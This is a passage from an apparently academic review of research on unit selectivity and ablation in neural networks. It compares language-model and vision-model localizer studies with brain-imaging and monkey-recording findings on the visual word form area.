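For the final reading test, the model judged 100 new strings, half of them real words. In one control task, it chose the panel that completed the pattern in each of 12 picture puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices. In the other, it chose which of two pictures matched a sentence. The table shows the change in normalised accuracy compared with the intact model.

| Task | Word-selective units silenced | Random units silenced |
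|---|---|---|
| Real word or invented? | −32% | −21% |
| Picture puzzles | no significant change | −21% |
| Matching a sentence to a picture | +10% | −13% |

Removing this many units at random impairs reading about two thirds as much as removing the word-selective units does. The difference is more striking in the control puzzles, where performance falls after random removal but not after removal of the word-selective units. The result is therefore evidence as much about which units the puzzles can do without as about which units reading needs.

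Some of this pattern follows from how Honarmand and colleagues chose the units. They kept silencing units until reading failed, so a reading deficit was almost certain, even on new words. The intact puzzle scores were not guaranteed in the same way. But they also tried other parts of the model, including its vision encoder, where silencing units impaired puzzle performance more than reading, and settled on the fully connected layers because these gave the selective deficit. This is reasonable as exploration, but a fair test of selectivity would need new control tasks. The choice of layers also weakens the comparison with the VWFA, which is part of the visual cortex, because these units are in the part of the model that handles language.

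Twelve puzzles are also very few, since each is worth more than 8 percentage points. Honarmand and colleagues repeated the ablation 20 times with new samples of localizer images but the same puzzles, so their statistics cannot show that other puzzles would be spared. The deficit did appear in two smaller models. In Pixtral-12B, reading performance fell and the puzzle score did not change significantly. LLaVA-NeXT-13B scored below chance on the puzzles even before the ablation, so its results cannot show whether the deficit was selective.

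The damaged model did not clearly have trouble reading letters. It wrongly answered that "yammerring" looks like an invented word and that "rackle" is a real one. In several of the published errors, the model repeated the string correctly, so it had recognised the letters but failed to judge whether they formed a word. Other answers were empty or meaningless.

Honarmand and colleagues describe the deficit as phonological, meaning that it concerns the sounds of words. Accuracy fell by 8% on items such as "beaf", which sounds like a real word, but did not fall significantly on items such as "golve", which looks like one. However, the difference between these two changes may not itself be significant. The human data they used for comparison show losses on both kinds of item (9% and 6%), and the title of the study that collected those data attributes the human deficit to spelling, not sound.

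Partial silencing would match dyslexia more closely, since the VWFA in dyslexia is less active but not absent. Honarmand and colleagues multiplied the selected activations by factors between −2 and 4, and only a factor of zero reliably produced the selective deficit. Other factors had little effect or made the model incoherent.

### Sentences and lists of non-words

The method for finding the word-selective units came from earlier work on text-only models. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a localizer that neuroscientists use to find the language areas of the human brain. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and selected the units that responded most reliably to the sentences.

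Here a unit is one of the numbers that each transformer block passes to the next. A model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per block has 131,072 units. AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced as few as 0.125% of a model's units, or about 164 in a model of this size. They tested ten models on three sets of language tasks, including judging whether sentences are grammatical.

Silencing the language units lowered average performance by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d). Silencing equally many random units lowered it by only 0.1, averaged over three random choices per model. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B continued with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing a random 1% of its units, but with repetitions of "fool" after losing the same number of language units. Silencing the language units impaired judgments of grammar and sentiment much more than decisions about whether a passage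 answers a question.

This is good evidence that the models use the selected units, and the trend was the same in all ten models. It does not show that the units are used only for language because, as AlKhamissi and colleagues point out, a model without them cannot understand its instructions and so fails any task given in words. People with damage to the language areas can often still do arithmetic, but a text-only model receives arithmetic problems as language too.

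For reasoning and social understanding, the same method gave mixed results. To find units for demanding tasks, AlKhamissi and colleagues contrasted hard with easy arithmetic. To find units for reasoning about other minds, they contrasted stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. Each time, they silenced the top 1% of units. Only three of ten models showed the expected loss in mathematics, and four showed it in questions about beliefs.

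### Did either study use more than two grades?

Both studies selected units with a two-way contrast. The four kinds of image in the reading study could have formed a short series, but pooling three of them removed any order. A unit that responds to any printed letters would pass this localizer just as well as one that responds only to real words. However, the reading test required the model to separate real words from invented ones, which the localizer did not do.

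AlKhamissi and colleagues did use four conditions, but only to describe the units after selecting them. The conditions were new sentences, scrambled sentences (real words without grammar), sentences with invented content words (grammar but little vocabulary), and non-words. In the human language areas, sentences produce the strongest response, non-words the weakest, and the other two conditions fall in between. The selected units showed a similar pattern, while random units did not. The four conditions do not form a simple series from less to more language, because each of the two middle conditions lacks something the other has.

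More stimulus grades would be most useful for selecting units. In a reading model, one localizer could contrast false fonts with consonant strings, and another could contrast invented words with real ones. If the network has separate detectors for letters and whole words, silencing the units from the letter contrast should impair its ability to name single letters. Silencing the units from the word contrast should impair its ability to judge whether a string is a word but leave letter naming intact. If silencing either set causes the same losses, the two contrasts probably measure one general preference for text. Ablation after a two-way contrast cannot distinguish separate detectors from a general preference.

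### Later tests of the method

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested the localizers for reasoning and social understanding more widely, in 11 language models and 5 vision-language models. They silenced the 1% of units that the localizer ranked highest, the 1% that responded least, or a random 1%. Silencing the top units did not lower performance significantly more than silencing the other groups on any of the tests. On a set of mathematics problems, silencing the least responsive units lowered performance most. Silencing units from the mathematics localizer also harmed social reasoning more than silencing units from the social localizer.

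This is strong evidence against those localizers, but not against the language localizer, which Jamaa and colleagues did not retest. The contrasts may be the problem, since the social localizer had only ten stories per condition and the mathematical one covered only addition and subtraction.

A narrower contrast can also work fairly well. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences for 67 kinds of grammatical rule. They used half of the sentences to select units and the other half to test the effect of silencing them. Silencing the top 1% lowered accuracy by 7.6 percentage points on average, compared with 1.7 for random units. The average loss ranged from 0.8 points in one model to 20.9 in another, so a result from one model may be a poor guide to the next.

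The finding by Kryvosheieva and colleagues most relevant to graded tests is that the reliability of a measured preference did not predict how much the model depended on it. For each rule, they selected units from each half of the sentences separately, and the two selections overlapped by 63% to 95%. But the rules with the most consistent units did not show larger losses after ablation.

Studies from 2026 extend the method to other tasks and show that the results depend heavily on the choice of localizer. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) applied several social localizers to 13 models. The estimated effect for its first prediction was 0.59 with one set of stimuli and 0.19 and 0.14 with two others.

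Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, avoided response contrasts and selected units by their estimated effect on the answer. They used pairs of inputs with different correct answers, such as "the key", which calls for "is", and "the keys", which calls for "are". For each unit, the estimate is

effect ≈ (a′ − a) · g

where a and a′ are the unit's activations for the two inputs, and g is how much the model's preference for the original answer changes when the activation rises slightly. If a unit goes from 2 to 5 and g is −0.4, the estimate is 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2. If another unit makes the same change but has a g of zero, its estimate is zero, although a response contrast could not tell the two units apart.

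Han and colleagues did this for 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They disabled the top 0.1% of units for one task and tested the model on all the others. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on tasks from the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains. Disabling the units for a language task lowered accuracy on other language tasks by 20.4% and on the remaining tasks by less than 0.5%. AlKhamissi and colleagues could not find this selectivity for language. The results may differ because Han and colleagues selected units for particular grammatical and lexical tasks instead of for sentences in general.

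Because this method selects units for their effect, we should expect a loss on the task used for selection. The losses on other tasks in the same domain are more informative. Han and colleagues replaced each activation with its value for the alternative input, which removes information and also pushes the model towards the wrong answer. However, setting the activations to zero or to their mean gave similar results. The study suggests that specialised units for reasoning exist and that simple contrasts are a poor way to find them. It doesn't show that a strong preference makes a unit important, since the units weren't selected by preference.

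### Selective units that hardly mattered

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues had already raised doubts about selectivity in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018). They measured how selective each unit in an image classifier was for one category, using an index like the one Gale and colleagues later criticised. They then silenced units one at a time and recorded how much the network's error grew.

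Silencing a network's more selective units does not necessarily do more damage. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, selectivity and damage were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on ten categories of photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less. Differences between layers partly explain this negative correlation. Selectivity rises towards the later layers, while ablations do more damage in the early ones, so pooling the layers lowers the correlation. When Morcos and colleagues examined each layer separately, the negative relation came mostly from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relation.

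The networks had a selectivity gradient for categories, with later layers more selective, but within those layers the most selective units were no more important than the rest.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, went further and changed selectivity during training, with the penalty mentioned earlier. A network normally learns by reducing its classification error. They added a second term:

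loss = classification error − α · (mean selectivity)

If α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so the network learns to avoid it. If α is positive, selectivity lowers the loss.

In ResNet18, a convolutional network trained on a set of small photographs, a moderate penalty on selectivity lowered its mean from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Lowering selectivity to about a third of its usual level left accuracy unchanged. Rewarding selectivity did much more harm than penalizing it, and a strong reward lowered accuracy to about 25%. In a second network, trained on another set of photographs, reducing selectivity never improved accuracy, but reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by only around 2%.

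The networks could have kept their selectivity despite the penalty by spreading it over combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted combinations, and found that these too became less selective as the penalty grew. In the last two convolution layers, however, the best combinations stayed about equally selective whatever the strength of the penalty. Evidently, information about categories has to become easy to read near the output, even if no single unit carries it.

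### Why these results are compatible

Morcos and colleagues found that selective units matter little, while AlKhamissi and colleagues found that removing a few hundred of them can severely impair a model. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments removed different things and measured different losses.

Removing one unit reveals little if other units do the same job. Suppose five identical detectors each send a signal of 1 to a later unit, which is active when the total exceeds 2. Removing one detector lowers the total to 4, so the later unit stays active. Removing three lowers it to 2, and the later unit becomes inactive. A localizer tends to select all five together because they have the same preference. Leavitt and Morcos cite a 2018 study by Amjad and colleagues that fits this explanation. In that study, removing single units gave the same result as in Morcos's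 experiments, but removing many units cumulatively suggested that selectivity is useful.

The choice of task also matters. If silencing a unit lowers accuracy on one of ten equally common categories from 80% to 50%, overall accuracy falls by only 3 points. With 1,000 categories, the same loss lowers it by 0.03 points. Zhou and colleagues found in 2018 that silencing a class-selective unit can lower accuracy on particular categories (though not always the one the unit responds to most) and raise it on others, so overall accuracy barely changes. Morcos and colleagues measured overall accuracy, whereas the reading study compared reading with other tasks, which is a better way to detect a specific loss.

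The experiments with a training penalty instead test whether a network could learn the task without selective units. A network that could have learned without them may still depend heavily on the ones it developed. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that class selectivity seems to be important for learning in the first phase of training, so units that a fully trained network does not need may have been useful earlier.

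High selectivity is still not a reliable sign of importance. The results of Kryvosheieva and of Jamaa show that units chosen for their preferences can matter a great deal, somewhat, or no more than random units, and that only ablating them can determine how much they matter.

### What ablation leaves open

Redundancy can hide a unit's role even when experimenters remove a whole group. If the localizer finds only two of the five detectors in the example, the remaining three still give a total of 3, and the group looks unimportant. A small drop in performance is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use the feature. Experimenters can remove more units, but larger groups contain more units with other roles. In the reading study, larger ablations eventually lowered the puzzle scores too.

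A large loss can be misleading for a different reason. Suppose a unit's activation is always between 9 and 11, and a later unit receives it with a weight of 0.5. Setting the activation to zero lowers the later unit's input by about 5, while the unit's normal variation changes that input by at most 1. The network may then fail because the resulting combination of activations never occurred in training, even if the unit carried almost no information. Setting the activation to its mean of 10 would remove the information without this large shift.

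Setting units to their mean can do more damage than setting them to zero, as Morcos and colleagues found in convolutional networks. One likely reason is that many units in such networks are inactive for most images, so zero is a more typical value for them than the mean. It is safest to try several replacements, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues and Han and colleagues did. Using random units as a control does not solve this problem if they have smaller typical activations than the selected units, because setting them to zero then changes less.

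Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A more than task B and another lesion does the reverse. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for one between English and Chinese in 17 language models. Silencing the units that mattered most for Chinese impaired Chinese more than English in every model, but both halves of the dissociation were significant in only 5. How clean the result was, and even its direction, depended on the definition of a unit's importance.

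Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that a network has separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) cites a 1993 experiment in which Plaut and Shallice damaged small reading networks to varying degrees and obtained crossed deficits without separate modules. Two tasks can use the same units but rely on them to different extents, so different kinds of damage affect the tasks differently.

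To test claim (c), that detectors of wholes combine detectors of parts, experimenters have to silence the supposed part detectors and record the later unit, not just the network's answers. In the toy network for the letter T, removing the horizontal-bar unit lowers the second-layer unit's response to the complete letter from 5.5 to 3, the same as its response to the stem alone, so the graded response disappears. The one-stage detector would still respond with 3 to the stem and 6 to the letter, even if its network also contained a horizontal-bar unit for some other purpose.

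## How artificial units differ from neural populations

In a network, an experimenter can read, silence or edit any unit. The 2007 experiment instead measured blood oxygen in cubes of cortex 3 millimetres wide, each containing hundreds of thousands of neurons. The same strings can produce the same rising profile in both systems for different reasons.

### Two sharply tuned groups in one voxel

Suppose a strip of cortex contains only two kinds of neuron. Letter neurons respond with 1 to any string of real letters. Fragment neurons respond with 1 to strings that contain frequent quadrigrams and with 0 to everything else. Both kinds are sharply tuned, but their proportions change from the back of the strip to the front.

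| Position, from back to front | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of letter neurons | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Share of fragment neurons | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Mean response to pseudowords | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean response to consonant strings | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The scanner records only the last two rows, which form a smooth selectivity gradient. But no individual neuron responds at an intermediate level, and only the mixture of neurons changes along the strip. The recording would be the same if every neuron at position 3 responded to consonants at 0.5.

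Averaging over people has a similar effect. Suppose each of four readers has a sharp boundary, with only letter neurons behind it and only fragment neurons in front. If the boundary lies after position 1 in one reader and after positions 2, 3 and 4 in the others, the group's average response to consonants across positions 1 to 5 is 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, which is a straight line even though each reader's response drops in a single step.

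Smaller voxels reduce the problem. In *Does the visual word form area split in bilingual readers?*, Zhan, Pallier and colleagues scanned 21 English-French bilinguals with voxels 1.2 millimetres wide, about a sixteenth of the volume of those used in 2007, and did not smooth the images. They found that the VWFA consists of several small, highly selective patches, which is evidence against a single uniform region. But each voxel still contains tens of thousands of neurons, so the scans cannot show what any one neuron detects.

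A neuron's tuning can disappear when its activity is averaged with that of nearby tissue. Lakretz and colleagues recorded simultaneously from neurosurgical patients with fine wires, which picked up single neurons and the pooled activity around them, and with larger contacts nearby, which picked up activity from more tissue. One neuron in the fusiform gyrus fired more for words containing *k*, *v*, *y* or *z*, letters that share a V-shaped fork. The pooled activity at the same wire still distinguished words with forked letters from words without them, but the activity at the nearest large contact did not.

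In the five fusiform neurons whose activity was easiest to predict, one of the two main patterns of variation correlated at 0.45 with the number of forked letters in a word, compared with only 0.07 for the corresponding correlation in the pooled activity from the same wires. Lakretz and colleagues chose these neurons for their predictability, so the comparison is weak evidence of how common such tuning is. It does show that some cells can have a strong effect even when the pooled recording shows a weak one.

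### Mixed voxels and mixed units

A voxel that contains word neurons and face neurons responds to both kinds of image, much like a unit in superposition. But the voxel's mixed response comes from pooling separate neurons, whereas a unit in superposition responds to both kinds of image itself.

The mixing in a voxel comes from the measurement, which adds together the activity of the neurons inside it. Suppose a voxel contains one neuron for words and one for faces. A word and a face each produce a total of 1, so the experimenter cannot tell them apart. Later brain areas may receive the two signals separately and so be able to distinguish them. A finer recording would let the experimenter distinguish them too.

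In superposition, the network itself mixes features within units. Suppose two units store three features, so that a word activates the first unit, a face activates the second and a car activates both. The experimenter can read both activations exactly, and the next layer receives the same two numbers. If both are 1, the image contains either a car or a word together with a face. There is no finer recording that would distinguish these cases, and the code works only because words and faces seldom appear together. The experimenter has to analyse the units jointly, as Gorton did with a sparse autoencoder.

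An intermediate response should therefore be interpreted differently in voxels and network units. In a voxel, it may not describe the response of any single neuron, whereas in a network unit it is the signal that later units receive, even if it corresponds to nothing a person could name. Neurons can also have mixed selectivity, so a voxel may combine cells that each respond to several features. The VWFA may be especially mixed, since *Revealing the co-existence of written and spoken language coding neural populations* reports that it contains populations for both written and spoken language.

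Networks also make it easier to find what a unit prefers, because a computer can adjust an image until the activation stops rising. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* describes a circular problem in the brain, where researchers need the optimal stimulus to understand what an area encodes but must understand the area to know which stimulus is optimal. Graded strings, like contrasts between chosen categories, can only reveal preferences that researchers thought to test.

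### Copies, scales and layout

Convolutional networks repeat every detector across the image, 49 times in the IT stage of CORnet-Z. The LCD model explains the rise across grades by supposing that practice dedicates more neurons to common fragments. In a convolutional stage, however, a detector for QU has as many copies as a detector for QH. Common fragments can have more detectors only if training produces more channels for them, so experimenters testing this explanation should count channels.

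Shared weights also make position invariance simple to obtain. Agrawal and Dehaene point out that convolution and pooling easily explain units that respond to a letter at any position, though they do not explain the ordinal code. The cortex has no known way to copy connection strengths from one part of the visual field to another, so it has to obtain invariance by other means, and in the VWFA the invariance is incomplete. *Position sensitivity in the visual word form area* (Rauschecker, Bowen and colleagues, 2012) reported that the pattern of activity across voxels contained information about where a word was.

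Artificial units also differ from neural populations in that their activations can be rescaled without changing the function the network computes. In a network whose units replace negative sums with zero, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 9 and dividing its outgoing weights by 9 leaves the input to later units unchanged, but it can change the measured gradient. Suppose a layer has two units. One responds with 1 to both consonants and words, and the other responds with 0 to consonants and 1 to words. The layer's mean response to consonants is 0.5 times its mean response to words. Rescaling the second unit raises its response to words to 9, so the ratio falls to 0.1 and the layer looks much more selective.

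Dividing by the response to the top grade corrects for the scale of a whole layer but not for differences in scale between its units. Experimenters can standardise each unit before averaging, which gives weak and strong units equal influence. Neurons have limited firing rates, so their responses can vary less in scale. However, scale also affects brain scans, because the same amount of neural activity can change blood oxygen by different amounts in different places.

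A standard network has no cortical layout. Its units have positions relative to the image, but its channels have no order, and shuffling them along with their connections does not change its output. Vinckier and colleagues measured a gradient along 56 millimetres of one gyrus, a distance that has no equivalent within a single network layer. Layout also affects what a scanner can find. If 5% of the neurons in every voxel preferred words, no voxel would stand out, but the same neurons packed into a few voxels would form an obvious word area. A localizer in a network finds scattered units as easily as clustered ones.

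Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) observed this clustering as it developed (*Rapid formation of a word-selective area in macaque IT through visual experience*). They imaged the surface of the anterior inferior temporal cortex in two macaques over about 20 sessions in which the animals saw 30 Chinese words in varying sizes, positions and rotations. A word-selective area appeared and expanded, with stronger responses to the trained words. The monkeys received different amounts of juice with different sets of words, so some of the growth might reflect reward, but the benefits also extended to words they had not practised. The result has so far been reported only in a conference abstract. It is relevant to the sign problem in the human data because familiarity usually weakens the response to a stimulus, but here strengthened it during early learning.

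### The same strings, a different task

A feedforward network with fixed weights gives the same activations every time it receives the same image, unless someone adds noise, as van Vliet and colleagues did. The response of the visual word form area (VWFA) depends on what the person is doing as well as on the image.

In *Engaging in word recognition elicits highly specific modulations in visual cortex*, White, Kay and colleagues (2023) flashed strings of four letters or four simple shapes for 150 milliseconds while 15 people looked at a central dot. In some scans, participants decided whether the letters formed a real word, or whether a gap in one of the shapes was at the top or the bottom. In other scans, they ignored the strings and reported whether the dot turned slightly red.

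Attention usually increases the response to a stimulus. When participants judged letters instead of ignoring them, the response rose to 1.67 times its level in VWFA-1 and 1.77 times in VWFA-2, two subregions of the visual word form area. When they judged shapes instead of ignoring them, the response fell to 0.72 times its level in VWFA-1 and 0.18 times in VWFA-2. Judging the stimuli therefore cut the ratio of the shape response to the letter response by more than half in VWFA-1 and by about 90% in VWFA-2. The stimuli were the same, so a change of task could alter a selectivity gradient without any change in the neurons' tuning.

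White and colleagues suggest that language regions send excitatory signals back to the VWFA only when a person is trying to read. The VWFA's activity was more closely coupled to that of language regions during the word task, which fits this explanation but does not show which way the influence runs. A putative Broca's area showed the same combination of effects, but the other visual regions they examined did not. This resembles the 2007 experiment, in which Broca's area also had a gradient that the LCD model does not explain.

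Responses at the top of the graded series also vary across studies and tasks. In a 2007 study, pseudowords and real words produced similar responses. In the study by White and colleagues, pseudowords produced 1.62 times the response that real words did when participants had to tell the two apart, and 1.28 times when they ignored the strings.

Feedback can even reverse a contrast. Suppose a region's tuning produces a response of 0.4 to consonant strings and 0.6 to words. In a memory test, consonant strings require more effort, so feedback adds 0.5 for them and only 0.1 for words. The totals are 0.9 and 0.7, and the region appears tuned to consonant strings. Such feedback may explain the earlier studies in which consonant strings activated this cortex more than words did. The VWFA can also become active with no writing in view, as in the studies of spoken language and Braille reading cited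 by Chauhan, McCook and White (2024).

A feedforward image network cannot have such effects, which makes its gradient easier to interpret. Models that process both pictures and text are a partial exception because the question is part of their input, so a unit in the language part may respond differently to the same image when the question changes. A graded test on such a model has to keep the question fixed or vary it deliberately.

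### Do layers correspond to stages in the cortex?

To compare gradients, researchers usually match layer depth to position along the cortex. Much of the support for this match comes from studies that predict brain activity from network activations.

In an early and influential example, Güçlü and van Gerven (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Reveal a Gradient in the Complexity of Neural Representations*, used a network with five convolution layers and three fully connected layers, trained on about 1.2 million photographs. Their brain data, which other researchers had recorded, came from one person who looked at grey-scale photographs. For each voxel and each layer, they fitted a formula of the form

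predicted response = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

where the a's are the layer's activations for a photograph and the w's are weights fitted to the voxel. A layer had between 1,000 and 147,968 activations but only 1,750 photographs were available for fitting, so the method also penalised large weights. The remaining 120 photographs tested the predictions.

Güçlü and van Gerven then assigned each of 25,915 voxels to the layer that predicted it best. They dropped voxels that no layer predicted better than chance, which left 13% of the original set. The table shows the results for four areas, including the lateral occipital complex (LOC), ordered from the back of the brain to the front.

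| Area | Mean layer | Correlation of predicted and measured responses |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 1.8 | 0.51 |
| V2 | 2.3 | 0.46 |
| V4 | 3.0 | 0.30 |
| LOC | 4.9 | 0.30 |

A hierarchy would produce this order, and Güçlü and van Gerven called it strong evidence for one. Later, *A large-scale fMRI dataset for the visual processing of naturalistic scenes* reported a similar correspondence between AlexNet's layers and areas along the ventral pathway, and *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* described the pattern as common to many networks trained to recognise objects.

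The match is loose, however. V1 and V2 are only half a layer apart, and a correlation of 0.30 means the network accounts for about 9% of the variation in V4 and LOC. Accuracy was also related to the layers' mean activity and to voxel noise, so a poor fit in the later areas may reflect the data more than the brain's code. When Güçlü and van Gerven used single feature maps (the activations of one detector across the image) as predictors, no map accurately predicted only one voxel, and no voxel depended on only one map. Voxels that pool neurons with different tuning would produce this result, as would correlated feature maps.

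Receptive field size could also explain the order. Receptive fields grow from V1 onwards, and from layer to layer in a convolutional network. A voxel that responds to a large part of the image will therefore tend to match a deep layer, whatever features it encodes.

### Predicting V4 without a shared hierarchy

St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2022, tested this alternative by separating three meanings of "hierarchy":

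- In an *integration hierarchy*, later areas respond to larger parts of the image.
- In a *compositional hierarchy*, the responses of later areas take more processing steps to compute.
- In an *entailment hierarchy*, a model of a later area must contain the features needed to model the earlier areas.

A network can have one kind of hierarchy without the others. For example, suppose two units take their input directly from the pixels, one from a small patch and the other from a large patch. They form an integration hierarchy, but both compute their output in a single step.

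St-Yves and colleagues used data from eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a 7-tesla scanner, about 213,000 trials in all. They trained one network to predict activity in V1, V2, V3 and V4 together, and a second model with a separate, independently trained branch for each area. They compared both with AlexNet, which had learned its features by classifying photographs. In all three models, each voxel's prediction could draw on every layer, so the researchers did not assign layers to areas in advance.

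The single-branch network predicted brain activity better than AlexNet did in 80% of voxels on average. The four-branch model was about as accurate as the single-branch one in V1 to V3, and more accurate in 68% of V4 voxels. The four-branch model had more adjustable weights, but neither design had a clear advantage once the researchers equalised the number of weights. The models differed much more in internal organisation than in accuracy.

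| | AlexNet | One branch | Four branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the prediction that needs the lower half of the layers, V1 | about 60% | about 60% | about 75% |
| The same share, V4 | about 30% | about 30% | over 90% |
| Entailment index | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

In AlexNet and the single-branch network, deeper layers became more important from V1 to V4, as Güçlü and van Gerven had found, but this did not happen in the four-branch model. Receptive fields grew from area to area in both networks trained on brain data, so the growth did not require a compositional hierarchy.

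To obtain the entailment index, St-Yves and colleagues froze the features that one area's branch had learned, then fitted new weights to predict another area from them. For each pair of areas they calculated

Δ(i, j) = accuracy for area i with features from area j − accuracy for area i with its own features

averaged over the voxels of area i. In an invented case, features trained on V4 predict V1 as well as V1's own features do, which gives a Δ of 0. Features trained on V1 predict V4 with a correlation of 0.25, while V4's own features reach 0.40, which gives −0.15. This asymmetry is the sign of entailment, because V4's features include what V1 needs but V1's do not include what V4 needs. An index of 1 means that all pairs of areas follow this pattern, and 0 means that transfer is equally good or bad in both directions. For the brain data themselves the index was 0.0, but St-Yves and colleagues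 warn that noise makes this value hard to interpret.

The study shows that a network's single-branch design can produce the order of brain areas along its layers. A match between layers and areas is therefore weaker evidence for a hierarchy in the brain, much as Network B made a gradient weaker evidence for a detector hierarchy. Güçlü and van Gerven's result is also less surprising, because features with large receptive fields have to be in the deep layers of a network with only one path.

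The brain may still have a hierarchy. The four-branch model is clearly wrong as anatomy, as St-Yves and colleagues say, because deleting its V1 branch would not affect the others, whereas inactivating V1 in the brain greatly reduces activity in V2, V3 and V4. Each branch also began with the same two fixed layers from an AlexNet trained on photographs. The networks trained on brain data explained at most 78%, and in some cases only 37%, of the variation that the stimulus could explain, and the unexplained part might require a hierarchy. The single-branch and four-branch models also made very similar predictions, so whether a model is hierarchical can depend on small differences in its output.

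*High-Level Visual Encoding Model Framework with Hierarchical Ventral Stream-Optimized Neural Networks* (2022) reports contrasting results from models that first learned to predict lower visual areas, then used that information to predict higher ones. These models predicted V4 and the lateral occipital area better than control models did. Information about lower areas can therefore help predict higher ones, which is compatible with the finding that a model can do well without that information.

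None of these networks learned to read, and the strict comparison by St-Yves and colleagues stops at V4, well behind the VWFA, so the correspondence between layers and cortical stages is still an assumption for reading networks. A network and a brain may both progress from detecting edges to detecting letters without the network's fourth layer corresponding to any particular cortical area. Claim (c), that detectors combine simpler detectors, needs evidence about connections in both networks and brains. Even inactivating V1 shows only that later areas depend on its signals, because they would lose their input whether or not their detectors combine V1's detectors.

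### Letter positions in the monkey cortex

Recording from single neurons avoids the averaging in voxels, and researchers can control how much practice monkeys have had with letters. *The inferior temporal cortex is a potential cortical precursor of orthographic processing* describes recordings from hundreds of neurons in V4 and the inferior temporal cortex (IT) of untrained macaques. Simple weighted sums of the IT responses performed well on a range of tasks with letter strings, while sums of the V4 responses did not. A difference between earlier and later cortex can therefore exist in an animal that has never learned about words, so an increase from one stage to the next is not in itself evidence of reading.

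The most direct test of the code that Agrawal and Dehaene found in their network comes from two macaques. Agrawal and colleagues recorded wirelessly from IT while the monkeys saw a large set of four-letter strings, before and after five days of training with strings chosen as "words". In each session, the monkeys completed at least 360 trials in which they judged whether two strings were the same. The first string was always a "word" and appeared in varying positions, and the second always appeared in the centre.

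The monkeys improved, and made more errors on mismatched pairs when the strings resembled words. Many neurons preferred specific letters. Most of these coded the letter's position in the image, within the half of the visual field opposite the recorded hemisphere. A few also coded its ordinal position. After training, the population distinguished the strings better, and the receptive fields of a few neurons had broadened. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a shift towards ordinal coding in some neurons might explain the improvement.

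In a 2025 talk, Agrawal again described image-position coding as dominant in these monkeys, but said that the network's code aligns with the recordings. This reading is generous, because the recordings show that neurons with an ordinal code can occur in IT, whereas in the network such units outnumbered image-position units even before the final averaging step. The difference might come from the amount of training, since the network saw about 1.3 million images of words and the monkeys had five days, or from shared weights and pooling, which make it easier for the network to discard image position. Training monkeys for longer could help separate these explanations, because only the training explanation predicts that the ordinal code would eventually dominate.

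Primates may also have good reason to retain information about image position. *Object recognition in primates* (2024) points out that the visual system needs precise information about a target's location to guide the eyes there in a single movement. Networks trained only to name objects have no such task. Yakubovskaya, Ramezanpour and colleagues (2026), in *The macaque IT cortex but not current artificial vision networks encode object*, report that macaque IT cortex and artificial networks also differ in how they encode position. If so, the low share of image-position units in the last stage of a reading network reflects the absence of such a task in its training, and should not be used to predict the share in the VWFA.

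The monkey recordings seem to have appeared only in conference abstracts, which do not specify the number of neurons, the share of each type, or whether ordinal neurons existed before training. The laboratory has also studied human readers, and Agrawal announced the publication of that work in *PNAS* in October 2025.
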